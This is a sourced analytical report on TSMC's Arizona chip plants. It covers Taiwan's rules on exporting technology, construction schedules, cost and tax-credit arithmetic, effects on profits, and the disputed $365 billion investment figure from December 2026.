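### What can Taiwan's government control?

Like other Taiwanese companies, TSMC needs government approval for any foreign investment above NT$1.5 billion, or about $46 million. *Taiwan to keep advanced chip tech* (Chen and Chin, 2025) reported that Karen Kuo, a spokesperson for the president, explained this the day after the ceremony and said the government had known about the deal in advance and would assist. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that officials would first carry out a "thorough legal review", but a rejection would have been surprising because the president's office had already promised to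 help.

In July 2026, the economics ministry's Department of Investment Review let TSMC put $20 billion of capital into its subsidiary TSMC Arizona to build a fab and an advanced packaging plant (Han (2026), in *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). That is a fifth of the March 2025 pledge. The department appears to review the money in installments as TSMC prepares to send it, instead of ruling once on the whole pledge. This gives the government several chances to set conditions or refuse. Refusing would hurt Taiwan, though, because it has promised Washington large investments in return for better tariff terms.

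Taiwan's government limits which technology TSMC can take abroad. The N-1 rule requires TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least one process generation behind its newest in Taiwan, and the stricter N-2 rule requires at least two. On 12 March 2025 Liu Chin-ching, the minister heading the National Development Council, told lawmakers that N-1 applied to the new American investment. KMT legislator Wang Hung-wei had asked whether the government would hold TSMC to the same rule in America as it had in China, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC’s U.S. investment* (2025). By January 2026 the policy in force was N-2, according to Zuhair's *TSMC and Taiwan to Pour $500 Billion Into U.S. Chipmaking*.

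The change matters for TSMC's second Arizona fab, which is due to start making N3 chips in volume in 2027. By then, TSMC would need to have N2 running in Taiwan under N-1, and a generation newer than N2 as well under N-2. A16 is the obvious candidate, but only if officials count it as a full generation rather than a refinement of N2. Because node names are labels, the government has some freedom to make the rule stricter or looser without changing its wording.

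Neither rule limits how many fabs TSMC builds in Arizona. It could put 30 percent or more of its newest capacity there and still comply, as long as it had introduced later generations in Taiwan first. The rules therefore protect Taiwan's lead in technology much better than its share of production, and the silicon shield depends on both.

### Half of America's chips

Darson Chiu, who heads an Asia-Pacific business confederation, said in March 2025 that the shield's safety would depend on whether Trump was satisfied or pushed for more. Within seven months, Trump's administration did push for more. Lutnick called for half of America's chips to be made domestically and suggested that Taiwan was considering a move on this scale in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee". Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun replied that Taiwan had no such plan and that the Americans had not raised the condition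 in trade talks, according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025).

The dispute was partly about whether "half" meant half of Taiwan's chip production or half of the chips that Americans use. Ars Technica described the demand as moving half of Taiwan's production, which would be an enormous change. Half of the chips that Americans use is a smaller amount, and for the newest nodes TSMC's plans might already cover about 43 percent. Taipei may have objected more to the principle than to the number, because accepting a quota would have meant agreeing that Washington could decide how much of the industry Taiwan kept.

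Taiwan kept the N-2 rule after the January 2026 trade deal. When TSMC pledged its second $100 billion in July, the Cabinet took much the same position as in March 2025. It respected companies' decisions to expand in the United States and supported more fabs at home (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*). It also said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*), but it did not promise to keep any particular share of production there.

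## Are the factories being built on time, and what do they cost?

The delays TSMC announced for its first two Arizona fabs were a good reason to doubt the timetable for the rest. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the first fab would start production in 2025 instead of 2024 because the site did not have enough workers who knew how to install chipmaking machines. TSMC wanted to fly in technicians from Taiwan, and Arizona's building unions objected until the two sides reached an agreement that December. In January 2024 Liu delayed the second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. But the first fab reached volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, the year originally planned.

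Permits were another problem. Wei said at National Taiwan University in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Local officials had never regulated this kind of plant, so TSMC had to help write the rules. Wei said there were 18,000 of these rules and that they cost $35 million.

He was no more optimistic after the White House ceremony, and said at the June 2025 shareholders' meeting that the enlarged project would be hard to deliver on schedule. TSMC had not published a schedule for three of the fabs, though it presumably had an internal one.

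One permit came quickly. TSMC broke ground on the third fab on 29 April 2025, months earlier than planned, after obtaining an air permit, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). Wei had said that TSMC was talking to the government about speeding up approvals, so the administration probably did help in this case.

### The schedule, plant by plant

In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC had begun moving equipment into the second fab and would start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to a Chinese transcript of the earnings call on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. TSMC's target for the third fab is still the end of the decade, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC aims to open the first packaging plant before 2029, a goal that an executive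 repeated in April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

| Plant | Process node | First target | Current target | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | 2024 | met in late 2024 | volume production |
| Second fab | N3 | 2026 | third quarter of 2027 | built, installing tools |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | end of the decade | end of the decade | under construction |
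| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | none | none | early work since spring 2026 |
| Fifth fab | newer than A16 | none | none | groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 |
| Sixth fab | newer than A16 | none | none | planned |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | none in March 2025 | before 2029 | early construction |
| Second packaging plant | not given | none | none | planned |
| Research center | not applicable | none | none | planned |
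| Plants added in July 2026 | 2 nanometer or newer for the fabs | none | none | planned |

TSMC's second Arizona fab is due to open in the second half of 2027, about a year later than the original target of 2026, which TSMC set in 2022. The target had slipped to 2028, but TSMC moved it up in January 2026 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported.

The third fab's schedule is harder to judge because the sources disagree. Focus Taiwan also reported in January that equipment installation there would begin in 2026, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gave September 2027 as the date for moving equipment in. The difference could reflect a delay of nine months or more. More likely, the January report gave the second fab's date for the third by mistake. Chen expected the second fab's equipment to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026,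 which is roughly what happened.

If tool move-in at the third fab starts in September 2027, the official target looks cautious. The first fab took about two years to get from tool move-in to volume production, and the second should take less than one. At those speeds, the third would reach volume production between the summer of 2028 and the autumn of 2029.

The fabs from the March 2025 pledge are much less certain. In 2025 Wei named the nodes that the announcement had left out, and TSMC has since added A14, the generation after N2 and A16, to its plans for Phoenix. According to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026), it is unclear how many of the fabs will use A14. TSMC expects to start volume production of A14 in 2028 but has given no date for Arizona. AMD, which designs server processors, has said it plans to use A14 there.

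TSMC has not settled how many plants the July 2026 pledge will pay for. On that month's earnings call, Wei spoke of "probably additional four or more fabs" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). An analyst asked whether that number included both chip fabs and packaging plants, and Wei said yes. The City of Phoenix, however, understood it as four chip fabs.

Wei gave a better guide to the pace in October 2026, when he said TSMC would build five or six plants overseas over the next several years, besides the 13 it was planning in Taiwan. The overseas figure has to include any plants in Japan and Germany. Arizona alone had at least ten plants still to finish, so on this plan many of the Arizona plants would have to wait.

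The plant now operating seems to be running well. The City of Phoenix reported in July 2026 that the first fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, was comparable to yields in Taiwan. According to GeekRadar, Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, though one device can contain several.

### Did Arizona slow down Japan?

In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC was delaying its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, partly because it was putting money into the United States ahead of possible tariffs. TSMC denied it and said its American investment would not affect its plans elsewhere.

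TSMC had planned to open the Kumamoto fab by the end of 2027, but in October 2026 Wei said it would open in 2028. By then TSMC had upgraded the plan to 3-nanometer chips, which could have delayed the fab even without the Arizona project. A shortage of money is a weak explanation, because TSMC held $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026. A shortage of experienced engineers would be a better one, but there is no public evidence of how TSMC divided them between the two sites.

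### Why a fab costs more in Arizona

The cost gap with Taiwan is widest in construction. In January 2023 Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said that the building and its facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. He blamed labor, permits, safety rules, inflation and the cost of learning to build in a new place. Wei said in his 2025 talk that TSMC had brought in about half the construction workers from Texas and had to pay for their moves and housing.

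Labor matters much less once a fab is running, because machines move and process the wafers. Materials are a bigger problem. Wei said that chemicals cost about five times as much in America as in Taiwan, and that TSMC was shipping sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Phoenix.

The largest cost of an advanced wafer is depreciation, which is the price of the building and machines spread over the years TSMC uses them. The machines come from the same few suppliers and cost about the same anywhere, so a fab can cost far more to build in Arizona without making its wafers far more expensive.

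Suppose a fab in Taiwan needs a $3 billion building and $15 billion of machines. If the building costs four times as much in Arizona, the total rises from $18 billion to $27 billion, or 50 percent more. If the building is depreciated over 20 years and the machines over five, annual depreciation would be $3.15 billion in Taiwan and $3.6 billion in Arizona, or 14 percent more. Depreciation is only part of the cost of a wafer, so if everything else cost the same, the percentage gap in cost per wafer would be smaller still.

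Published estimates of the cost gap between making chips in America and in Taiwan differ mostly because they include different costs. Morris Chang, TSMC's retired founder, said in 2022 that making chips in America cost about 50 percent more than in Taiwan. He was drawing on TSMC's experience since the 1990s with a small plant in Camas, Washington, and his figure covered the full cost of manufacturing there. Because the plant is old, TSMC would have finished depreciating many of its machines long ago, so labor and materials would make up a larger share of the cost than at a new plant.

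Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights estimated in March 2025 that processing a wafer in Phoenix cost less than 10 percent more than in Taiwan. He put labor at under 2 percent of the cost and equipment at well over half. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that July that chips from Arizona cost AMD more than 5 percent but less than 20 percent extra. Her figure is based on the price AMD pays, so it also depends on how much profit TSMC chooses to make. Hutcheson's and Su's figures are more useful than Chang's for judging the new fabs because they concern the actual site and modern chips. But neither applies to a fab's first year, when TSMC is paying for a full set of machines and selling few wafers.

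### The effect on TSMC's profits

TSMC does not publish its cost per wafer in Arizona, but it tells investors how much its overseas fabs reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. In October 2025 it said the reduction for that year would be one to two percentage points, instead of the two to three it had expected (TSMC, 2025). In October 2026 Huang put the reduction for 2026 at nearly two points. He expected it to grow to three to four points over the next few years as more American fabs started up.

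TSMC's revenue for 2026 should be about $176 billion if the fourth quarter matches its forecast. Two percentage points of that is $3.5 billion, and three to four points would be $5.3 billion to $7 billion a year. The guidance also covers Japan and Germany, so Arizona's part is smaller. TSMC's gross margin was still 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. In July Huang expected the start of 2-nanometer production in Taiwan to reduce the margin by three to four points in the second half of the year, more than all the overseas fabs combined.

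The Arizona subsidiary's results have been erratic. Taiwan News reported that it lost about NT$14 billion in 2024, then made a profit of NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and only NT$41 million ($1.3 million) in the third. Tim Culpan, a journalist who covers TSMC, attributed the drop partly to a power failure at an outside gas supplier, which stopped the fab and ruined wafers that September. Investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) expected depreciation and construction expenses from the second fab to reduce profits too.

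By July 2026 the first fab was contributing to TSMC's profits, according to Chen. This shows that the fab can cover its expenses at the prices the group assigns to it, but it is weak evidence about costs, because a subsidiary's profit also depends on how TSMC divides revenue among its own companies.

### The tax credit

Trump's tax law of July 2025 raised the CHIPS Act's tax credit from 25 percent to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025. The first fab was already running by then, so most of its equipment gets the old rate, but the second fab and everything after it can get the new one. A company that owes less tax than the credit is worth can have the government pay it the difference.

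The $27 billion fab from the example above would earn a credit of up to $6.75 billion at the old 25 percent rate and $9.45 billion at the new 35 percent rate. That would cut its net cost to $20.25 billion or $17.55 billion, compared with $18 billion for the same fab in Taiwan. The new rate would therefore cover the whole difference in construction cost. The real saving would be somewhat smaller because offices do not qualify, and Taiwan has its own tax breaks. Trump had attacked Biden's grant to TSMC, but the credit increase he signed may be worth more to the company than the whole grant.

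The 2025 law didn't change the credit's deadline, which requires construction to begin by 31 December 2026. A company can meet the test by starting significant physical work or by incurring 5 percent of the cost, and must then continue the project. The second and third fabs clearly qualify, and the fourth fab and the first packaging plant probably do. TSMC held the groundbreaking for the fifth fab less than four weeks before the deadline.

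Later fabs could miss the deadline unless Congress extends it. Treasury rules sometimes let a company treat connected plants on one site as a single project, so TSMC may be able to argue that it has already started the later fabs. If that argument failed, TSMC would lose more than $9 billion on each fab of the size in the example and would have much less reason to build them in Arizona.

### How much of the money has moved?

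Between 2020 and 2024 TSMC's board authorized about $24 billion for the Arizona subsidiary, in steps of $3.5 billion, $3.5 billion, $4.5 billion, $5 billion and $7.5 billion. With the $20 billion that Taiwan's economics ministry approved in July 2026, the total is roughly $44 billion. That is about 27 percent of the $165 billion planned in March 2025 and 17 percent of the $265 billion planned now.

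Actual spending could be lower or higher than $20 billion. It could be lower because TSMC may not have sent all of the money yet, or higher because the subsidiary has also sold bonds, receives federal money and has revenue of its own. The comparison still shows that TSMC had not yet asked for permission to fund most of the planned investment.

TSMC does not publish its annual spending in Arizona, so any estimate of how long the work will take depends on an assumed rate. At $20 billion a year, spending $165 billion would take about 8 years and $265 billion about 13. The remaining time would be shorter in both cases because TSMC has already spent some of the money. But $20 billion is about a third of TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026, which is $60 billion to $64 billion and also has to pay for the expansion in Taiwan.

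The budget is growing, though. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected about $75 billion for 2027, according to Wallstreetcn. If a third of that, $25 billion a year, went to Arizona, spending the $265 billion would take between 10 and 11 years. TSMC could finish sooner by giving Arizona a larger share, but Wei has said the schedule depends on the market and customers' demand, so a slump in AI spending would lengthen it.

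### The ceremony of 4 December 2026

On 4 December Wei and Trump broke ground on the fifth phase of the Phoenix site. Wei announced an additional $100 billion investment by TSMC, which Trump said brought the company's total to $365 billion. Some outlets took the money to be new. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, gave the site's potential total as $365 billion, and Deutscher wrote that the $100 billion came on top of the $265 billion already committed.

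TSMC corrected this the same day. A spokesperson said that Wei had been referring to the $100 billion he announced on the July earnings call, and that the company's "official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). When Reuters asked the White House about the difference, an official stood by the $365 billion figure.

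TSMC's correction was already public when the White House published *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) the next day. It repeated the larger total, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

TSMC's figure is almost certainly correct. The company decides what it will spend, and hiding $100 billion of spending from its shareholders would be a serious matter. The U.S. Department of Commerce had also given the total as $265 billion in July. Trump evidently counted the July money twice, an easy mistake because Wei had called it "additional" five months after announcing it. TSMC might yet invest more in America, since Wei said in October that it was evaluating sites in Texas, but it had not said how much it would spend there.

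Wei and the White House also gave different job figures. Wei predicted 40,000 construction jobs, 18,000 new jobs at TSMC and 20,000 indirect ones, or 78,000 in total. The White House promised more than 100,000 direct jobs in its release, according to EconoTimes. TSMC had given the same construction figure as Wei in March 2025, when the project was $100 billion smaller. In July 2026 the company employed just over 3,500 people in Arizona.
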